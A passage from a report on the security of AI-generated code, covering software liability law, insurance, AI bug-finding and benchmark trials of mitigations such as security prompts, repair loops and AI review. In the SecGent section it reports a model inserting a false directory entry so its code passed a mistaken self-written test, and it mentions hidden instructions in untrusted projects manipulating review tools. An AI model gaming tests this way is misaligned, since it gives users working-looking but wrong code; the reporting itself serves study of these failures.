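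The teams with the security bonus were also larger on average (6.5 students against 5.3). By the end, they had written about 50% more server code and 79% more app code, according to the paper's regression. Harmless extra lines lower the number of alerts per line without removing any flaws.

The bonus formula produced the strangest result. The ratio of new to old alerts per line averaged 4.9 for the server code of teams with the security bonus and 2.7 for that of the others. Rass and colleagues describe the higher number as a greater improvement, but a ratio above 1 means that alerts per line increased. A team that starts with almost no alerts can reach a high ratio by adding a few, so the formula also gives teams a reason not to start clean. (The differences in this ratio were not significant.)

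The experiment had only 14 teams, so it could not settle whether rewards work, and it did not examine AI-written code. It does illustrate a difficulty that both managers and people who design rewards for models would face. They can easily reward a drop in alerts, but alerts may drop for reasons that have little to do with security.

### Liability in the United States

Making companies pay for the damage caused by their software's security flaws would make them bear the cost without anyone having to design a bonus. In the United States, companies seldom pay. When Musser's article appeared in November 2025, victims could sometimes sue if faulty software caused a physical injury, as when a heart monitor burned a patient's heart. But under the economic loss rule, courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Software licences also commonly disclaim liability, and courts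 routinely enforce those disclaimers.

Federal regulators have penalised companies for poor security, but the penalties don't compensate victims. In 2023 the Biden administration called for a software liability law. Congress had not passed one by the time of Musser's article, and the Trump administration had shown no particular interest in one. In June 2025 the administration revoked much of an order that had imposed further security requirements on federal contractors.

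Most proposals would make companies liable for vulnerabilities but not for other bugs. Musser considers this arbitrary and compares two disasters that each caused about $10 billion in losses. In the NotPetya attack of 2017, state-backed hackers planted malicious code in a small Ukrainian company's accounting software. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled computers around the world, with no attacker involved. The proposals would expose the Ukrainian company to liability but not CrowdStrike, although CrowdStrike was the one that had apparently cut corners.

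Such a law could also harm the people it is meant to protect. One proposal would have excused any company that released a repair within 90 days of learning about a vulnerability. A company close to the deadline would have an incentive to rush out a repair even if it broke something else, because it would be liable for the vulnerability but not for the new bug. Repairs can have other drawbacks for users, too. Intel once fixed a flaw in some of its processors with an update that slowed them by up to 50%.

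Musser would instead treat software developers more like doctors or lawyers, who must work with the care that is normal in their profession. A developer who failed to do so would owe compensation only to customers with a contract and a few others in a similar position. This would exempt open-source volunteers, who have no contract with their users, and limit the risk of ruinous claims. When the software company SolarWinds was attacked, 425 of the 500 largest American companies used its product. Even if a law capped each claim at 15% of SolarWinds' annual revenue, those customers together could have claimed almost 64 years of revenue.

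One advantage of a professional standard for AI-written code is that nobody needs to establish who wrote the faulty line. A court would ask whether the firm reviewed and tested its product as a competent developer would. But the standard depends on what other developers do. If most of them stopped reading the code their agents write, a firm that did the same could argue that it had followed normal practice. Juries can override professional custom, but Musser expects them to do so only in exceptional cases.

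The main objection to limiting claims in this way is that many victims have no contract with the developer. If a shop buys its software from a vendor and an attacker steals the customers' data, the shop can sue the vendor but the customers can't. Musser replies that the shop's own losses are large enough to make the vendor careful. In the invented example, however, a vendor liable only for the shop's $80,000 loss would still skip the $10,000 review, because the review pays for itself only if the shop's loss exceeds $200,000. Musser's reply is convincing when a breach costs a business millions, but much less so when a small firm's software holds many people's data.

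### The new European rules

The European Union has gone further, with two laws that take effect in stages. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. So far, only its reporting duty fully applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available (or within a month for severe incidents).

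Most of the other obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). These will matter more for prevention because they include designing products securely. Products already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later.

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that the reporting duty covers older products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. But the duty applies only to problems the manufacturer knows about, and manufacturers do not have to search their old products for them. On its own, the duty helps customers and regulators learn about attacks sooner but gives a company little reason to look for flaws in code it has already sold.

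The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable to compensate people harmed by defective products, whether or not the manufacturers were careless (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). It explicitly covers software and AI, and it makes defects easier for victims to prove. That could be important for AI-written code, since a victim would struggle to show how a company had produced or checked a particular line.

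Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update could bring them under the new ones. In June 2026, several countries, including Germany and Finland, had published only draft laws, and, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, many others were not making progress.

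The Directive would not solve the problem in the online shop example, because it compensates individuals for injury, property damage and the loss or corruption of personal files, but not for purely financial losses. Customers whose card details leaked would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law. For an ordinary data breach, the European and American rules therefore differ less than a reader might expect from the phrase "liability for software".

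### Insurance and disclosure

Insurance could turn a remote risk into a yearly expense. If insurers charged less to firms that review their code, firms would have a reason to review it. If premiums didn't depend on review, insurance would make moral hazard worse, because an insured firm has less to lose from an attack. Insurance also covers only losses a firm would otherwise have to pay, so it can't replace liability for harm to customers.

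Software is also unusually hard to insure. If an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with an independent 1% chance of a claim in any year, it can expect about 10 claims a year and will rarely face more than 20. If all the clients run the same program and one flaw exposes them all, the insurer will on average face no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average is still 10 claims a year, but an insurer that had saved for only 20 would go bankrupt. Musser cites this kind of shared risk as a reason companies struggle to insure themselves against such losses.

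AI may increase the shared risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few models, a fault in one model can affect all of them, and that even separately developed models may have similar weaknesses. Log injection, for example, appears in code from every model family that researchers have tested for it. However, an attacker still has to find the flaw in each program separately, so the risk is less concentrated than it is for identical copies of one product. Governments could cover the most extreme losses, but taxpayers would then bear part of a cost that software companies created.

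Disclosure is meant to help buyers who can't see how secure a model's code is. If AI companies published how often their models' working programs fail security tests, buyers could compare the models. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have much information about their models that outsiders can't see, partly for commercial reasons. Several governments have begun to require more transparency, but too recently to judge the effect. A published failure rate would be most useful to buyers who bear the risk themselves. It could also matter in court, where a firm that chose a tool with a poor record would find it harder to claim it had been careful.

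### Cheaper bug-finding for both sides

The problem might shrink if AI made finding flaws cheap enough. Recent results from Firefox are encouraging. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) report in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities there in two weeks. A later model, Mythos Preview, identified 271 security bugs that Mozilla dealt with in a single version of the browser.

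Finding a possible flaw is only the first expense. Pesoli and colleagues, who all work at security companies, divide the cost of each vulnerability that a project accepts and repairs as follows:

cost per accepted vulnerability = (finding + validation + preparing repairs + review and release) / number of genuine vulnerabilities

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system produces 1,000 vulnerability reports at $2 each and that 100 of them are genuine. Checking every report takes half an hour at $100 an hour, or $50,000 in total. Preparing the repairs costs $30,000, and reviewing and releasing them costs $20,000. Each genuine vulnerability then costs $1,020, including $20 to find it. Making the search free would reduce the total by only about 2%.

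AI can also reduce the later work by writing tests that demonstrate a flaw and by drafting repairs. Pesoli and colleagues expect maintainers' time to become the bottleneck, since somebody still has to decide whether each change is safe to release. Mozilla has staff and systems for this, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may receive just as many reports and have no help. The volunteer also has to spend time rejecting false reports, and the sender doesn't compensate them for it.

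Attackers have the same tools, but cheaper searches for flaws do not translate directly into more successful attacks. Pesoli and colleagues cite a Verizon report in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability and 22% with stolen credentials, so many attackers have easier options. A flaw is also worth much less than a reliable attack. In 2024, one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for a working attack on an iPhone, a price that reflected the skilled labour required.

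That labour is probably becoming cheaper as well. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that turning a known flaw into a working attack no longer always requires a specialist. Defenders can still search their code before anyone else sees it, and they can repair a flaw once for all their users. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, or one user who has not installed the repair.

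In the online shop example, suppose AI cuts the price of an equally thorough review from $10,000 to $3,000. The firm's own expected loss is $4,000, so it buys the review without any law or subsidy. If AI also triples the chance of an attack on unreviewed code to 15%, the firm's expected loss rises to $12,000 and it has even more reason to pay. But customers of a firm that still skips the review face an expected loss of $90,000 instead of $30,000.

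Cheap tools should therefore help most where someone is responsible for the code and knows it needs checking. They help users much less when an application's builder never thought about security, or when nobody maintains an old product. Attackers can search that software just as cheaply, and there may be no one left to fix the vulnerabilities they find.

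## Trials of mitigations during development

Programmers who use a model can seldom change its training, but they can change what they ask for, test and repair the code it returns, and choose the libraries and languages it works with. These measures take computing time and sometimes break features, so a trial that counts only vulnerabilities can make the measures look better than they are.

### Security instructions

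Adding a request for secure code to the prompt takes almost no effort, but few developers seem to do it routinely. The code editor Cursor reads standing instructions from files in each project. In *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026), only about 4.4% of the instructions in a sample of these files concerned security.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, report large gains from security guidance. They gave eight models 1,350 pairs of prompts in nine languages. The first prompt in each pair was vague, omitted details such as who could reach the program, or asked for something unsafe, like switching off certificate checks. The second added guidance on security. With the first prompts, more than 56% of each model's programs were vulnerable. The second prompts reduced the rate by 37% to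 45%, depending on the model. (The paper does not make clear whether these are relative reductions or percentage points.)

The second prompts did more than mention security. In the paper's example, both prompts ask for secure code, but the second also lists risks such as command injection. Where a request conflicted with security, Ma and colleagues reworded the request itself. They ran no functional tests, so a program could count as an improvement even if it left out a necessary but unsafe feature.

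On the conflicting requests, the net gain was only 12 points, which implies that the share of insecure programs fell from 52% to 40%. In 19% of these pairs, the first program was secure and the second was not. Chance could explain these reversals without the guidance having spoiled good code, because the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the two programs in a pair were unrelated, chance alone would produce them in 0.48 × 0.40, or 19%, of pairs.

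Zhao and colleagues found much smaller gains on SusVibes, where agents add features to large projects. Their standard prompt already contained a general reminder about security. In one trial, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet picked the likely weaknesses from a list before writing the code. In another, the prompt named the type of weakness that the security tests would check for.

| Instruction | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
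|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Prompt names the tested weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

These strategies lowered functional correctness by 7 points when the agent picked the weaknesses itself and by 1.6 points when it was told the right one. The paper's introduction gives the 7-point figure without making this distinction. When the agent chose, it picked about seven types of weakness per task, though usually only one was relevant, and it often missed that one. Even the better strategy raised the number of secure solutions only from 22 to 28 out of 186.

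A defence can easily break a feature. One CWEval task stores a visitor's preferred language in a web header, where a line break would let an attacker add headers of their own. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* describes two checks that a model wrote for this task, which in simplified form are:

```javascript
if (!/^[a-zA-Z]{2,3}(-[a-zA-Z]{2})?$/.test(value)) return header;  // accepts one language only
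if (value.includes('\r') || value.includes('\n')) return header;   // rejects line breaks only
```

Both checks stop the attack, but the first also rejects lists such as `en-US, en;q=0.9`, which browsers often send. The model made this kind of mistake in four of five attempts when its prompt included descriptions of possibly relevant weaknesses.

In the same study, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted 48 CWEval tasks. When the prompt included a request for security as well as function, the share of programs that passed the security tests rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that did both rose only slightly, from 86.7% to 87.9%.

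The benefit of a general request also depends on the model. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested one on CyberNative, a set of short programming tasks. The share of Python programs rated safe rose from 14% to 96% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 11% to 58% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These gains are far larger than those on SusVibes, probably because the danger is much easier to see. Some CyberNative tasks ask for an unsafe function by name, so a model that has learned that the function is unsafe can replace it. On SusVibes, an agent has to infer what could go wrong from a feature request and a large project, and a request to write secure code does not identify where the risks are.

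### Guidance for the particular task

Xu and colleagues (not the group behind ProSec) developed a method called BRACE to tell the model where to look:

1. A separate model reads the request and lists weaknesses that might arise. It does not see any finished code or the benchmark's answer.
2. Software checks the list against MITRE's catalogue, discards invented entries, and looks up the official description and advice for the rest.
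3. The coding model receives the original request with this text added at the end.

On CyberNative, BRACE raised the average share of safe programs from 84.3% with a general request to 95.4% for six commercial models, and from 33.9% to 91.2% for four smaller open-weight models. The smaller models reached only 44.2% when the prompt listed random weaknesses instead of the relevant ones, but 88.0% when it gave the names and numbers of the relevant weaknesses without advice about them. This is good evidence that the models already knew most of the defences and needed a reminder of which one applied. Listing more weaknesses did not always help, and a prompt with 100 of them reduced the safe share of C++ programs to below 40%.

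The percentages are less certain, because a small language model judged whether each program was safe, and it agreed with human labels on only 84% of a sample of generated Python programs. This part of the evaluation also did not test whether the programs did what was requested. In the paper's example, the request specifies a text and a space too small to hold it, and the program written with BRACE shortens the text to fit, which is sensible but not what the user asked for.

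Xu and colleagues also used two benchmarks that run the code. The table shows how often the models produced a program that both worked and was secure.

| Benchmark | No instruction | General request | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, six open-weight models, ten attempts per task | 49.7% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| BaxBench, Gemma 4 31B, one attempt per task | 33.8% | 37.3% | 42.2% |

BRACE reduced the functional score by about two points on CWEval and four on BaxBench. It also added little for Qwen3.6-27B, which already responded well to a general request. On CWEval, the model went from 71.4% to 87.4% with the request alone and to 89.1% with BRACE.

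Guidance can also come from an organisation's own security requirements. In the trial by Farinha, software matched words in each task to a security manual and returned the relevant requirements, without any example code. On DualGauge, the programs passed none of the nine log injection tests without the requirements and all nine with them. On BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 applications under each of three prompts:

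| Prompt | Applications that work | Work and are secure | Secure share of working applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| With requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Naming the tested weaknesses | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The requirements made working applications safer, but fewer applications worked, so the number that were both working and safe hardly changed. Some of the additional applications that failed the functional tests did so only because they were stricter than the tests allowed.

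The third prompt had an unfair advantage because it listed the attacks to expect, which a real developer would not know in advance. The model could add defences against those attacks and leave out others that might have made the functional tests fail. BRACE and Farinha's software had to infer the risks from the task. That is fairer, but the risks are easier to infer in benchmark tasks than in ordinary work because benchmark designers chose the tasks for known weaknesses. Many everyday features have no such weakness, and for these the extra guidance can only slow the work or break something.

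### Repair loops

A repair loop checks finished code and returns any problems to the model, which tries again. Le and colleagues used CWEval to compare four ways of checking code written by GPT-5.4 mini. FALCON, their own system, attacks the program and examines what it does. In a second version, a model writes complete security tests, including the expected output. The other two checks read the source code, one with CodeQL and one with a language model. None of the four had access to the benchmark's tests. The table shows the change from the first round to the fifth, in percentage points.

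| Check | Improvement according to the check | Actual change in working, secure code |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Model reading the source code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Tests with a model's expected outputs | +11.8 | −1.7 |

FALCON raised func-sec@1 from 61.3% to 86.6%. A team using the model judge would have seen steady progress even though its code was no better. The tests with expected outputs probably failed for a different reason. Whoever writes them must know the correct output for every hostile input, and a mistake makes the coding model change good code. FALCON only has to detect whether an attack did damage.

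CWEval's short functions suit this approach because a script can call each one directly. On SusVibes, FALCON increased the share of working, secure solutions by only 3.2 to 5.0 points across four models. GPT-5.4's share rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, but about 64% of its working solutions were still insecure, down from 71%. The share of solutions that worked rose slightly for all four models, so the repairs did not reduce functionality.

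The loop can repair only the flaws that its attacks reveal, and on SusVibes the same model wrote both the code and the attacks. Le and colleagues found that stronger attackers and more attempts exposed more flaws, but both cost more to run.

A model can also review its own code without outside evidence, but it can miss a flaw even when it thinks about security. In *SecReason* (2026), the models' reasoning mentioned security in 16.7% to 66.7% of their insecure CWEval answers, depending on the model. In the paper's main example, the model reviewed its own code and did not notice what it had left out. *SecReason* therefore proposes warning the model while it is still writing the code.

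### Tests that the model writes itself

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* proposes SecGent, which writes tests before generating the final code. A model first drafts a deliberately insecure solution and uses it to search MITRE's catalogue for relevant weaknesses. It then writes one functional test and one security test. The coding model receives the weaknesses but not the tests, and may repair its program up to twice if it fails. SecGent keeps a repair only if it makes a failing test pass without making a passing one fail.

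With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of CWEval programs that both worked and were secure rose from 81.2% to 92.1%. The version without repairs reached 89.4%, which was most of the gain, and repairs added the remaining 2.7 points. Repairs added 4.8 points for Gemma 4 and 1.2 for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

Repairs mostly made broken programs work. Of the 71 programs that became both working and secure after repair, across five models, 66 had not worked before. The security test may still have been useful because it discouraged repairs that restored function by removing a defence.

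Another 11 programs were working and secure until SecGent repaired them. Seven of the 11 came from one model, GPT-OSS, and four of those seven were for a log injection task. In one of the 11 cases, the task was to list a folder's contents with the command `ls -l`. The functional test wrongly required the folder's own name to appear in the list, so the model added code that inserted a false entry with that name. The program then passed both of SecGent's tests but was wrong. A mistaken test that a model writes itself can therefore mislead it in the same way as a faulty reward during training, although the damage is limited to one program.

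### Review and patching by AI

AI can also search existing code for flaws. Anthropic released Claude Code Security as a limited preview in February 2026. According to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, the tool traces how data moves through a project, checks each finding in several stages to remove false alarms, and rates its severity. It then suggests a repair, which a person must approve. Developers using it with Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including some that experts had missed for decades. This count does not measure how many flaws the tool missed.

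CSIS, a Washington think tank, also points out that source code cannot show how a company has configured its live systems, so the tool may be unable to determine whether an attacker could reach a flaw. Hidden instructions in an untrusted project could also manipulate the tool.

Measuring what a reviewer misses is difficult because it may find real flaws that the researchers did not expect. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) used security problems that an organisation had already recorded. In one case, the agent missed a recorded flaw that allowed private messages to be read, but it reported eight other problems with missing permission checks in the same service, all of which could have been genuine. A strict score would count this as a failure, although the service's owner would want to know about those eight findings.

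Even when a reviewer finds a flaw, the repair may not remove its cause. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, giving each agent the project and an input that made the program crash. Earlier benchmarks often accepted a patch if that input no longer caused a crash. *PATCHBENCH* also generated related hostile inputs, and used ordinary inputs and the projects' own tests to check that the program still behaved normally.

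| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Preserves normal behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

In OpenHands, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score nearly the same on the original crash test, which is weaker, but differ by 16 points on the full set of tests. Newer models therefore seem to be better at patching.

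A flaw in mruby, a program that runs code in the Ruby language, shows how a patch can stop a crash without fixing its cause. When a function call has many arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. It sometimes didn't, and a later part of mruby crashed when it tried to read the missing list. The developers corrected the packing rule, whereas an agent added a check where the crash occurred. The agent's patch stopped the original input from causing a crash, but other parts of mruby could still fail in the same way, and some Ruby programs would now silently run with the wrong arguments.

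Shen and colleagues chose only vulnerabilities whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, so agents probably do better on typical crashes. They also moved the vulnerabilities into newer versions of the projects and altered the surrounding code, because agents may remember old patches. On an earlier benchmark without these changes, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own.

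### Whether the builder and the reviewer miss the same flaws

A second model is most useful as a reviewer if it notices what the first one overlooks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula:

chance that a flaw escapes = average(*b*) × average(*t*) + covariance(*b*, *t*)

For each task, *b* is the chance that the builder writes a flaw and *t* is the chance that the reviewer misses it. The covariance is positive if both tend to be high on the same tasks. Suppose *b* averages 10% and *t* averages 20% across tasks. If the two are unrelated, an undetected flaw remains in 2% of tasks. But if all the builder's flaws are log injections, and the reviewer never notices log injection, one remains in 10% of tasks, even with the same averages.

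In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs people had written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ghanem reports a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. These also tended to fail together, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

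Most of these failures were not security flaws, and nobody appears to have measured whether models fail together when they build, review and attack the same software. Ghanem describes shared failure of this kind as a hypothesis. A model that writes a flaw may still catch it when asked to review it, as models in Blain and Noiseux's study did with most of their own proven flaws.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* provides some evidence that models differ in what they miss when reviewing code. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes read the relevant files and reported nothing. Repeating a review with the same model can also help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), only 52.2% of the findings from two reviews by one model appeared in both.

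*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers. It accepts that a builder and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots, and suggests requiring several different models to all approve a change. This would help whenever at least one of them notices the flaw. But models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public code, so using different companies' models is weak evidence that their blind spots differ.

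Tools that run the code may provide better independent evidence than another model. In Le and colleagues' CWEval trial, FALCON brought a large improvement even though GPT-5.4 mini wrote the code, planned the attacks and judged the unclear results. Running the program could show that the model's assumptions were wrong.

### Safe defaults and memory-safe languages

Developers can also make it easier for agents to write secure code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents wrote safer code when nearby code already protected against the same kind of weakness, even without instructions to imitate it. The effect was stronger when the task required them to read that code. Protections against unrelated weaknesses made little consistent difference.

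When models were told to follow a project's conventions, nearby code influenced their output more. This should help in a well-written project but could spread mistakes in a poorly written one. The result is consistent with the effect of library defaults in single functions, where models often used the most convenient call. Improving an existing project takes work, but it benefits every later request without the user having to remember a special prompt.

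Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, normally prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory reserved for its data. In C, a miscalculated size can let an attacker overwrite other data. In ordinary Rust code, the same mistake would usually stop the program, which is disruptive but much less dangerous. No published trial seems to have measured how much switching languages would reduce vulnerabilities in agents' work. In the CWEval results, memory errors were the rarest weakness and log injection was common in every language, which suggests that the benefit would be limited for small functions. The benefit could be much greater in large C and C++ projects, where memory errors remain a serious problem.

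### Human review

Most of these measures still need a person to approve the result, and AI increases the number of changes and reports that person has to read. Justin Cappos, who helped develop the format of a US government competition for AI security tools, says the tools did better than expected at finding and patching complex vulnerabilities. In NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, he also warns that many AI-generated bug reports are "a lot of junk".

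Even a fairly accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms if real flaws are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 changes contain a vulnerability. A tool that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the safe changes will raise 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. If each alert takes half an hour to check, the team spends 57 hours on them. If agents then triple the number of changes and the rates stay the same, checking takes 171 hours and the tool misses 12 vulnerabilities instead of 4.

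Reviewers under this pressure may start to approve any code the tool passes. Ghanem cites research showing that both experts and novices become less watchful when an automated system is usually right, and that training does little to prevent this. To counter it, a team can have reviewers form their own opinion before seeing the tool's result. It can also occasionally plant known flaws, which keeps reviewers alert and shows how many they catch. Both methods take time that a busy team may not have.

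Ghanem would therefore use automated checks where they work well and keep people responsible for deciding what the software should do. In the LocalAI example, a test can confirm that the server refuses to read files outside the models folder, but somebody first has to decide that it should refuse. LocalAI's developers did not state that rule in advance either, so leaving this decision to people helps only if they have the time and knowledge to think of the rule.
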